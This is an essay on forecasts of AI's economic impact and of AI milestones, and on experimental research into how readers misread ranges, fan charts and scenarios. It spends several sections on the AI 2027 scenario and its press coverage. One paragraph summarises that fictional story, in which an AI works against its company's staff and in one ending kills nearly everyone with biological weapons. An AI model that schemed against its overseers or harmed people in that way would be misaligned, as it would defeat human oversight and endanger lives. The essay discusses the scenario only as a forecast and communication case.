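The institute's survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026 gives another reason to look beyond the named scenarios. The median answers put AI's reach between the substantial and extreme scenarios, its use at the substantial level, and its tendency to replace workers slightly below the modest level. For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about inputs, the researchers ran the model once with each person's answers, which preserves any tendency for people who expect wide use to also expect large gains. The median result was a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle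 half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%.

### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they call annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year.

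They accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, because automation replaces scarce workers with machines that firms can keep adding. But in their view, five assumptions must all hold for it to happen soon:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
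- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

A list of assumptions like this can make the conclusion look less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of holding, would have a 17% chance of all holding, but that chance would be 70% if they always held or failed together. These assumptions are surely related, since fast automation would make automated research more likely and would probably attract investment. Moll and Imas don't multiply probabilities, and they say they aren't making a forecast.

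They point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario. That scenario meets some of their conditions because the model leaves out catastrophic risks, financial crises and the fall in demand when unemployed workers spend less. But the scenario also casts some doubt on whether all five conditions are necessary, since automated research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, yet growth reaches 15.4%. The fifth condition could be defended on the grounds that the scenario assumes very large productivity gains, which Korinek and colleagues acknowledge could include the effects of AI improving itself.

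Other models reach double-digit growth more easily. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70%. Moll and Imas's second assumption matters here because the other 70% of tasks hold back growth if people spend most of their extra income on them.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than the one in their article, because they could still win the bet if growth reached double digits, such as 12% in 2032.

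### Have forecasters been too slow?

The probabilities in the Karger study are easier to question than its growth forecasts, because forecasts of AI capability already have a track record. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

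Todd had taken part in a forecasting panel and also scored its forecasts. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

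The same kinds of people set the scenario probabilities. Superforecasters, the most pessimistic group about recent progress, gave slow progress 45% and rapid progress 12.6%. Todd's results are a good reason to lower the first number and raise the second, but we can't tell from them by how much. Benchmarks and revenue provide no evidence about household robots, and slow progress there could keep a world with brilliant software out of the rapid scenario. The misses also share causes, such as many forecasters not expecting the faster trend of 2024 to last, so ten forecasts that turned out too slow are much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

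In February 2026 a separate expert panel answered a short version of the Karger survey, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main study. The panel's median growth forecast under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly below the main study's 3.3%. The two panels had different members, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Conditional forecasts show how such a revision would affect the overall growth forecast. If the probabilities became 15% for slow progress, 50% for moderate progress and 35% for rapid progress, the weighted average of the economists' growth figures for 2025–2029 would rise from 2.5% to 2.8%. With the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the same change would raise the average from 3.7% to 5.0%. For readers who accept the economists' view of growth, a large error about the pace of AI can therefore have little effect on the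 overall forecast.

Todd found that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as many had predicted. This counts only slightly in the economists' favour, because in Korinek and colleagues' model even the extreme scenario stays close to the others until 2027. An economy that looked normal in October 2026 is therefore consistent with all three scenarios.

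## AI 2027: a scenario read as a prediction

Karger and colleagues published a probability with each of their scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a single detailed story, almost month by month, and has a year in its title. It reached people who seldom read forecasts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), one of them was the American vice president, JD Vance. In January 2026, after the group released its new model, several newspapers reported that the lead author had pushed back the predicted date of humanity's end. The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027.

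### One story, two endings and later medians

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, and by December it has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best person at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, and people survive.

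In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the scenario has two endings partly because a single ending might have made its authors look more certain than they were. But the endings diverge only in the autumn of 2027, after AI has taken over the coding, so they reflect uncertainty about what happens next but not about when AI reaches that point.

The doubt about the date was in a supplement. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave their own forecasts for the superhuman coder and the combined forecast of three professional forecasters:

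| Forecaster | Median year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Professional forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the story's date, though 2027 was one of the most likely years in the models behind them. The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began in early 2024, but 2028 by publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the authors kept the original date.

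### How the most likely year can come years before the median

A most likely year and a later median fit together easily when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival then | 8% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 17% | 20% |
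| Chance of arrival by the end | 8% | 24% | 36% | 45% | 52% | 58% | 63% | 80% | – |

The modal year is 2027, with a probability of 16%, more than any other year. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, even though they think there is a 76% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year.

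The mode, unlike the median year, also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The eight years from 2033 to 2040 together have 17%, slightly more than 2027, so a chart that groups them into one bar could put the peak there.

If a newspaper reports this forecaster's mode one year and the median the next, readers will see a delay from 2027 to 2030 even though the forecaster has not changed the forecast.

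Writing a story one likely step at a time can also make it too fast. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very disruptive happens. In any one month, most likely nothing does, so a writer who always picks the most likely course gets a story without disruptions. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one would be 63%. If such events delay AI more often than they speed it up, AI will usually progress more slowly than it does in the story.

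### What the newspapers compared

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the mistakes the group found in the January coverage. It says that Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror implied the group had been confident about 2027. It also says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared an old mode with the date from a median run of the new model, and mistook one author's settings for another's view.

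The charge of implied confidence fits Inc. best. Its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December, and the deaths come three years later in only one of the endings. The article misstated the story's events rather than its statistics, so more careful labelling of modes and medians would not have prevented the error.

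The Guardian was more careful. Its article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. But it still compares 2027 with "the early 2030s" for autonomous coding, and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* also calls 2027 the most likely year, includes the same remark, and makes the same comparison.

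The group's records allow a fairer one:

| | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | end of 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | start of 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Superintelligence, as the newspapers compared it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved, as the authors now expected slower progress. The AI Futures Project had announced that its new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" is therefore reasonable, but the two dates it gives for superintelligence are seven years apart.

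Kokotajlo also reversed much of the delay within a few months of the headlines. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that his median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The authors accept part of the blame, conceding that the comparison was an easy mistake to make because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. On 22 November 2025, before the January articles, they had added a note to the story's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Both the Guardian and the Independent did report that 2027 was the most likely year. But the note did not give the old medians, so the only prominent 2025 figure a journalist could use to measure the change was the mode, which was the wrong figure for that comparison.

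### A default that looked like a forecast

The 2034 date seems to have come from the new model's website, which at first opened with Lifland's settings because Lifland was the model's first author. A label beside the charts identified the settings as Lifland's, but journalists were writing about the better-known Kokotajlo and attributed the result to him. The clearest case is Inc., which reported that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034, though the authors don't include it in their list of outlets that made this mistake. The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's modelling and gave Kokotajlo's own "around 2030" separately, so the complaint against it is weaker.

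The date was not Lifland's forecast either. Lifland's median for AGI was the start of 2035, and the median for superintelligence, a harder milestone, could not be earlier. Lifland expected the Automated Coder later than the model predicted, but Lifland's median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's because the model leaves out ways AI could speed up chip production and the wider economy.

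The group responded by making Kokotajlo's settings the default. This is a sensible fix, since visitors are most likely to attribute whatever they see to him. It also works better than using Lifland's settings would have, because in August 2026 Kokotajlo adopted the model's date for the Automated Coder almost unchanged, moving it forward by only a month. Still, a visitor who never touches the sliders will take the first date on the screen for the group's answer, although the three authors each have their own numbers and the date reflects only one author's.

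### Was the title to blame?

Lifland concedes that the name contributed to the attention to the exact year, and that the authors had expected less of it. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

The project's own wording gave those readers some grounds for treating the scenario as a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander summarised the forecast as what "we think" will happen, with an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028, and gave no probability. The story's opening page calls it a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. Further down, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking all humans during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", and says this could happen up to five times slower or faster. The median apparently refers to the speed of the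 change, but a reader could easily take it to refer to the date. The group also admitted to titotal that a graph it had posted on social media did not closely match a typical run of its model.

The AI 2027 team had good reasons to write a concrete story. Vague forecasts are hard to check, and writing out each step exposes gaps in an argument. The team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that did not depend on solving the AI's misalignment within two or three months. They couldn't find one whose politics seemed realistic, and they count this among the things they learned. Dated details also let them compare the story with events, which a median alone would not have allowed. In August 2026 they judged that progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. Lifland also hoped that a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and would prompt others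 to write rival scenarios. The story did reach a wide audience, but Lifland was disappointed with the rival scenarios.

These reasons justify the dates inside the story, but not the date in the title. The authors could have kept the same months and endings under a title without a year, and lost little except perhaps some attention. Their next scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what they want governments to do, including delaying superintelligence until 2040, but a reader who remembers the earlier title could easily mistake the new date for another postponed prediction.

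None of this proves that the title or the story caused the errors, because no journalists were given a table of medians instead for comparison. Readers mistook RCP8.5 for a forecast even though it had no story, and the January articles were as much about a new model and its website as about *AI 2027*. Experiments would be the way to test whether vivid detail makes an outcome seem more probable. The authors also picked out articles that contained mistakes, so their selection doesn't show how common the mistakes were. Some coverage kept the uncertainty. Ross Douthat's introduction to his New York Times interview with Kokotajlo dramatically described a "machine god" by 2027, but said only that it "may" arrive by then.

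The faulty articles are also not separate pieces of evidence. The Guardian and the Independent used the same post by Kokotajlo and the same insult from a critic, and both pointed out that the new forecast had no date for humanity's end, so one may have followed the other. The articles still show that professional writers can report that a year is only the most likely one, quote the author saying that the median was later, and then treat that year as the old forecast a few paragraphs on.

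### As fast as technically feasible

Both newspapers also left out the conditions on the forecast of the superhuman coder. The supplement of April 2025 introduced that forecast as assuming no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. The same page described its final forecasts as taking account of geopolitics and the economy, so it is hard to tell what they assumed. In January 2026 the group defined its overall forecasts as predictions of what would happen in the world, and it settled on forecasting progress as fast as is technically feasible only in August.

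The condition can matter as much as the difference between a mode and a median. Take the invented forecast above as one for the fastest feasible progress, with its median of 2030. Suppose the forecaster also sees a 40% chance of government limits that would delay the milestone by five years whenever it would otherwise have come. Then:

| | Fastest feasible progress | Allowing for government limits |
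|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 24% | 14% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 52% | 31% |
| Median year | 2030 | 2033 |

The forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both columns. A reader who sees "2030" without the condition will think the forecaster sees a 50% chance of it happening by then, when the forecaster puts the chance at less than one in three. The most likely year is still 2027, at 9.6%, slightly ahead of 2032 at 9.4%.

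The authors had been making different assumptions, so part of any change between their January and August 2026 forecasts could come from the condition rather than from new evidence about AI. The condition's wording clearly puts a government ban outside the forecast, but a fall in investment is harder to place because it would slow AI without making faster progress less feasible.

Leaving out the condition can also make a successful policy look like a forecasting error. The group is campaigning to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed and it arrived that year, a newspaper that had printed only the technical date would report that the forecasters had been wrong by years, even though their forecast had never been tested.

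## Experiments on how readers understand ranges, charts and scenarios

The coverage of *AI 2027* showed that professional journalists can misread a forecast, but no experiment tested whether they would have understood a different version better. Researchers have run such experiments with forecasts of inflation, hurricanes, COVID-19 deaths and mobile phone sales. They show people the same information in different forms and ask what it means, often with questions that have a right answer.

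### Where readers put the probability inside a range

A range such as "2.8 to 6.9 years" doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) ran three studies of what people assume. Some readers thought the middle values were most likely, as in a bell curve, while others thought all values were about equally likely. People who were good with numbers assumed a bell curve more often, and so did people who saw a best estimate next to the range. Showing readers a simple picture of the distribution reduced the disagreement.

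*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* gave participants ranges for the yearly rainfall of invented towns and asked them to estimate the chance that rainfall would fall within various distances of the average. Numerate people were again more accurate overall, but they were more likely to treat every value in the range as about equally likely, which is hard to reconcile with the other result. Ranges that covered 95% of outcomes misled people about the shape of the distribution more often than ranges that covered about 75%.

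Neither assumption works well for waiting times. In the invented example from the first section, with independent inputs, the median wait was 4 years and the 80% interval was 2.8 to 6.9 years. A reader who sees only the interval and spreads the 80% evenly across it would put the chance of waiting more than 4 years at 67%. A reader who imagines a bell curve centred on the interval would put it at 71%. The right answer is 50%, since 4 years is the median. Both readers overestimate because short waits are bunched together and long ones are spread out. A bell curve is usually the wrong reading for dates of AI milestones, although Dieckmann and colleagues counted it as the correct reading of their ranges.

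Readers also interpret ambiguous ranges in line with what they want to be true. In two further studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017) found that people's motives and political outlook affected how they thought the likelihood was distributed within such a range. Skill with numbers did not prevent this, but the effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Investors in AI and campaigners for a pause might therefore each interpret the same interval as support for their own view.

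Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (2020) describes five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges made people notice the uncertainty and reduced trust only slightly or not at all. Vague verbal warnings reduced it slightly more. The experiments used facts that had already been measured, such as unemployment, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts.

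### Fan charts against simpler charts

A fan chart shows a central forecast as a line, with shaded bands around it that widen into the future. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) compared it with five other ways to present an inflation forecast. They recruited 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics students, central bank staff and financial journalists. Each person saw several formats in random order, with invented data, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

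The table gives the share of the public who answered three of the questions correctly.

| Format | Most likely value | Values near the forecast are likelier | Chance of inflation in a given range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast (a line only) | 80% | 54% | no answer possible |
| Dot plot of nine forecasters | 78% | 60% | no answer possible |
| Range containing 99% of outcomes | 81% | 60% | 17% |
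| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer dial | 86% | 65% | 42% |
| Fan chart, 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 68% | 50% |

About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts could find the central forecast, with no significant difference between formats, so the formats differed mainly in what else people learned. A point forecast doesn't show uncertainty, and half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell how much there was. The other half thought there was little. When the team asked for the chance that inflation would fall in a certain range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a number for the point forecast and the dot plot, although neither chart provides one. Almost all the experts saw that it was impossible to say.

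The paper reports that fan charts scored 50 percentage points higher than point forecasts on that last question, but a point forecast doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. A fairer comparison is with the box plot and the dial, which fan charts beat by 8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The plain range did much worse, partly because it showed only the limits for 99% of outcomes, and the team marked as wrong some answers that it considered understandable. Fan charts also gave no advantage on a question about how uncertainty changes further into the future. Among the public, 68% answered it correctly with a fan chart and 70% with a point forecast.

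Even with the best format, only half of the public could read off a probability given in the chart and its caption, compared with about 80% of the experts. People also preferred the simplest chart. On a scale of 1 to 7, the public rated the point forecast 4.9 for ease of understanding and the fan chart 4.1.

A second experiment, with 1,600 British participants, tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. People saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy and made their own forecasts. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a point or a fan chart, and later the actual result, which missed the bank's forecast by a random amount. They could revise their own forecasts at each stage.

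At first, people who saw a point forecast stayed slightly closer to the central bank's numbers than people who saw a fan chart. After the bank's forecast missed, everyone moved away from its numbers, especially when inflation had moved further from its long-run level, but people who had seen a fan chart moved away less. McMahon and colleagues compare this to insurance for the bank's reputation. Members of the public also started out too confident in their own forecasts, and fan charts made their ranges more realistic, particularly when the fan covered 90% of outcomes instead of 70%.

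Participants were sensible to stay close to the bank's forecast because the researchers had built it to be the best possible one, and its 90% band contained 90% of simulated outcomes. AI forecasters can't promise either, and Epoch AI's first 80% range for the growth of training spending lay entirely below its second. If a fan chart keeps readers relying on a forecaster after a miss, it will do so even when the forecaster's ranges are far too narrow.

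### Cones, bundles of lines and moving charts

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that shows where the centre of a storm may travel. *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty* compared five displays of such a forecast: three versions of the cone, a single track without uncertainty shown, and an ensemble of possible tracks. Participants judged the storm differently depending on which display they saw.

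The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* summarises a 2017 follow-up that looked for the reasons. People who saw the cone tended to mistake its width for the size of the storm, so they thought the storm was growing when the forecast was only becoming less certain. People who saw the bundle of tracks were less prone to that mistake, but some thought the storm was weaker further from the centre of the bundle. If one track ran straight through a place, they also thought the place was in more danger than the density of nearby tracks implied. In a forecast of AI capability, the widening band of a fan chart might similarly look like accelerating progress, and one steep line among many could attract more attention than it deserves.

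When several groups publish forecasts, someone charting them has to decide how many lines to draw. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with 1,299 people, using real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The researchers varied the number of forecasts, the colours, and whether the best and worst cases appeared. Some participants saw a median with a 95% interval instead.

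Trust rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off at between six and nine. The display with the 95% interval was among the most trusted, but also the most likely to lead people to predict the wrong trend. Participants trusted intervals labelled 50% or 25% almost as much as the one labelled 95%, so they seem to have responded to the band itself and largely ignored its percentage. Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether readers have understood a chart, and researchers who measure only trust could recommend a misleading one.

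A forecaster with thousands of simulation runs can't plot them all. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024) tested ways to choose which to show, in two experiments with 695 and 389 people, again using COVID-19 forecasts. No method was best on all 14 measures, which included accuracy, trust, effort and surprise at the outcome. On average, the most accurate predictions came from people who saw forecasts chosen by grouping similar ones and picking one at random from each group.

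This resembles choosing a few joint scenarios from a Monte Carlo simulation. If 80% of the runs fall into one cluster and 5% into another, each cluster still gets one line. Readers could easily take the two lines to be equally likely, unless the forecaster prints the size of each cluster next to its line.

People also use features of a chart that have no meaning. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) found that some people reading small sets of forecasts relied on where two lines crossed or where a line ended. The researchers think this helps explain why people favour particular predictions. The OECD's charts of time horizons also have only a few lines, and the point at which each one stops reflects a choice about where the measure stops working.

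None of these displays makes it easy to see whether two uncertain quantities move together. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested one that can show this. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result, drawn at random from the forecast. They compared it with error bars and with violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. People were about equally accurate with all three on most questions about a single quantity, but they were much more accurate with the animation on questions about two or three quantities, such as how often one would be larger than another.

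Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, found that animations helped in a more realistic task. People had to decide which of two underlying trends had produced some noisy data, and those who had seen animations needed less evidence to answer correctly than those who had seen static charts.

The method suits the invented example because each frame could show one draw of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In 100 frames, both would be below their central values about 25 times if they were independent, 37 times at a correlation of 0.7, and 13 times at −0.7. A viewer could notice that difference without knowing what a correlation is, whereas the tornado chart looks the same in all three cases. These experiments did not include a tornado chart, but error bars have the same main weakness because they also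 show the spread of each quantity separately.

Animations don't work in print, and a viewer has to watch enough frames to see a difference. With 20 frames, the expected counts would be 5 and 7, too close to tell apart.

Sliders, like those on the AI Futures Project's website, have even less evidence behind them. The closest study is *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*. Participants saw humidity forecasts for two cities. Some could control how much of the uncertainty appeared, while others saw a fixed display with the same information. Well-designed controls increased trust in the forecast. But those controls changed only the display, whereas a slider in an AI model changes an assumption and produces a new date. The study can't show whether people who move sliders learn which assumptions matter, or whether they stop when they reach a date they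 like.

### A detailed story that seems likelier than its ending

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and shows how readily people break it. The error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

One of their experiments involved 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension. The estimate for the combined scenario was more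 than three times as high, although a suspension must be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a suspension.

Critics of such experiments sometimes argue that people take the shorter statement to mean "a suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the result, because each group saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with.

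That design also allows a more charitable explanation, since no individual analyst gave inconsistent answers. The second group's question described a plausible route to a break in relations that the first group may not have thought of. If someone had mentioned Poland to the first group, its estimate might have risen above 0.47%. The mistake would then be failing to look for ways an event could happen, which a detailed story would partly correct. *AI 2027* could have both made its readers aware of a route to superintelligence and made that route seem too likely.

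The wording of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many men in a health survey had had heart attacks. When asked for percentages, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% made this error. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the later dispute over the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that counts make many such errors disappear. Judging by the heart attack figures, counts make this error much rarer but don't remove it. Counts are also harder to apply to a single future, which has no group of 100 to count, although a forecaster could refer to 100 runs of a simulation.

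### Scenarios in pairs and threes

Organisations that publish several scenarios usually hope the scenarios will make readers less sure of any one future. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) tested this with 68 business students in Turkey. The students saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's sales, stated their confidence, and decided how many units to make. One group saw only the sales. Two others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

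The researchers had generated the sales as random variation around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those given mild scenarios and 23.4 for those given strong ones. The average error of a commercial forecasting program was 10.7 units. The students' production plans were also worse with scenarios. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's, the difference between the groups largely disappeared, so most of it came from poor forecasts.

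Scenarios didn't make readers more cautious either. All three groups were far too confident, and only 6 of 408 judgements implied more variation in sales than there really was. Yet the students who had read scenarios rated them as useful, with averages above 4 out of 5.

The larger errors seem to come from how students combined the scenarios with the latest data. People tend to give too much weight to the last point on a chart. Without scenarios, a final week 10 units above the average raised the forecast by about 11 units; with scenarios, it rose by about 15. After a good week, students apparently believed the optimistic scenario and dismissed the pessimistic one, and did the reverse after a bad week. Reading both scenarios therefore had the same effect as reading only the one that matched the latest data.

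The experiment exaggerates the harm because the sales came from a random number generator, and the stories about rave reviews and a quarrel with a supplier had no influence on them. Students could therefore lose by using the scenarios but never gain. Real scenarios contain at least some information about what might change, so the experiment is better evidence about how people read them than about whether to publish them. If readers of AI scenarios have the same habit, a path with acceleration would seem right to them after an impressive new model, and a path with a stall after a disappointing one.

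Seeing two scenarios also changes how people interpret each one. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand and a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts than people who had seen only one. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because the forecasts assumed that it didn't happen.

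This could affect conditional forecasts such as those in the survey by Karger and colleagues, where the same economists forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If the contrast widened the gap between their answers, the difference they actually expect between slow and rapid progress is even smaller than the published 1.3 percentage points. Researchers could check this by giving some respondents only one scenario.

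The evidence that readers pick the middle scenario is weaker than many people assume. The former Bank of England policymaker Charles Goodhart has warned that an odd number of scenarios can mislead because people take the middle one as the central forecast, but his warning rests on experience rather than measurement. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal expected something similar and left out a middle scenario for that reason, so their experiment couldn't test it. They cite a 1987 study by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol in which seeing optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. Goodwin and his colleagues also cite research from 2000 in which people predicting how long a task would take focused on the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one, which suggests that an optimistic scenario can attract readers as strongly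 as a middle one.

In Karger's survey, the economists gave the middle scenario, moderate progress, a probability of 47%, the highest of any scenario. They may have thought it the most likely, or they may have favoured it because it was in the middle. To find out, a researcher would have to move that description to the end of a list and see whether its probability fell. The experiments above did not ask people to divide 100% among a set of scenarios, so they can't show whether readers treat unlabelled scenarios as equally likely.

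### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in the 1990s, and other central banks copied it. After large errors in its inflation forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) advised the Bank to drop the fan charts, publish selected scenarios next to the central forecast, and discuss uncertainty and past errors in words and figures.

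Bernanke objected mainly to how the Bank made the charts. It started from its past forecasting errors, then its policy committee adjusted the width and tilt of the fan with little supporting data or analysis. The result looked more precise than it was. The Bank also had no systematic way to account for dependence between variables. If the committee widened the fan for inflation, the fans for unemployment and growth should have changed too. Making the fans consistent would have required hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke considered impractical.

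Scenarios, by contrast, could show what the committee would do if a particular risk came true, and how much the forecast depended on assumptions the committee might not believe. Bernanke warned that too many scenarios could confuse the public.

AI forecasters can answer part of this criticism more easily than the Bank could, since several of them already run thousands of simulations in which all the inputs vary. The complaint about false precision applies more strongly to them, because much of the width of an AI forecast's range comes from someone's judgement about inputs that nobody has measured well, whereas the Bank could start from two decades of its own forecast errors.

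There was less evidence that fan charts failed as communication. It came from interviews, where most of the journalists and market participants said that the public paid the charts little attention and that news reports rarely showed them. Nobody tested whether people understood the charts. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* that the Bank's fans for inflation had been fairly well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. The fans for economic growth were less well calibrated.

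The Bank of England accepted all twelve of the Bernanke review's recommendations on the day the review came out, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February gave a central projection alongside scenarios. In April, when the war in Iran had thrown energy prices into turmoil, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast, Reuters (2026) reported. By July the Bank had restored the central projection, alongside two scenarios.

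Alan Taylor, a member of the policy committee, discussed the April report in a speech. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, explains that the three scenarios changed two inputs at once: the size of the energy shock, and "second-round effects", the further rises in wages and prices that it might set off. They lie along the diagonal of a table:

| | No second-round effects | Central judgement | Stronger effects |
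|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices follow the futures market | A | T | |
| More persistent energy shock | | B | M |
| Severe energy shock | | | C |

Readers who see only A, B and C can't tell how much of the difference comes from energy and how much from wages, so Taylor plotted all nine combinations. The size of the energy shock explained most of the variation in the first year, and second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third years. Taylor admits that the nine lines made the chart crowded. If a large shock sets off wage rises, the combinations on the diagonal are the realistic ones, and some of the others are very unlikely.

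The table also illustrates Goodhart's worry. T is what the Bank's traditional central forecast would have been, and it lies between A and B, so anyone who took B as the central forecast because it was in the middle would have expected higher inflation than the usual method implied. C was much more extreme, with energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile according to options markets. The three scenarios were therefore far from equally likely, and Taylor suggests that the Bank could add some guidance on probabilities.

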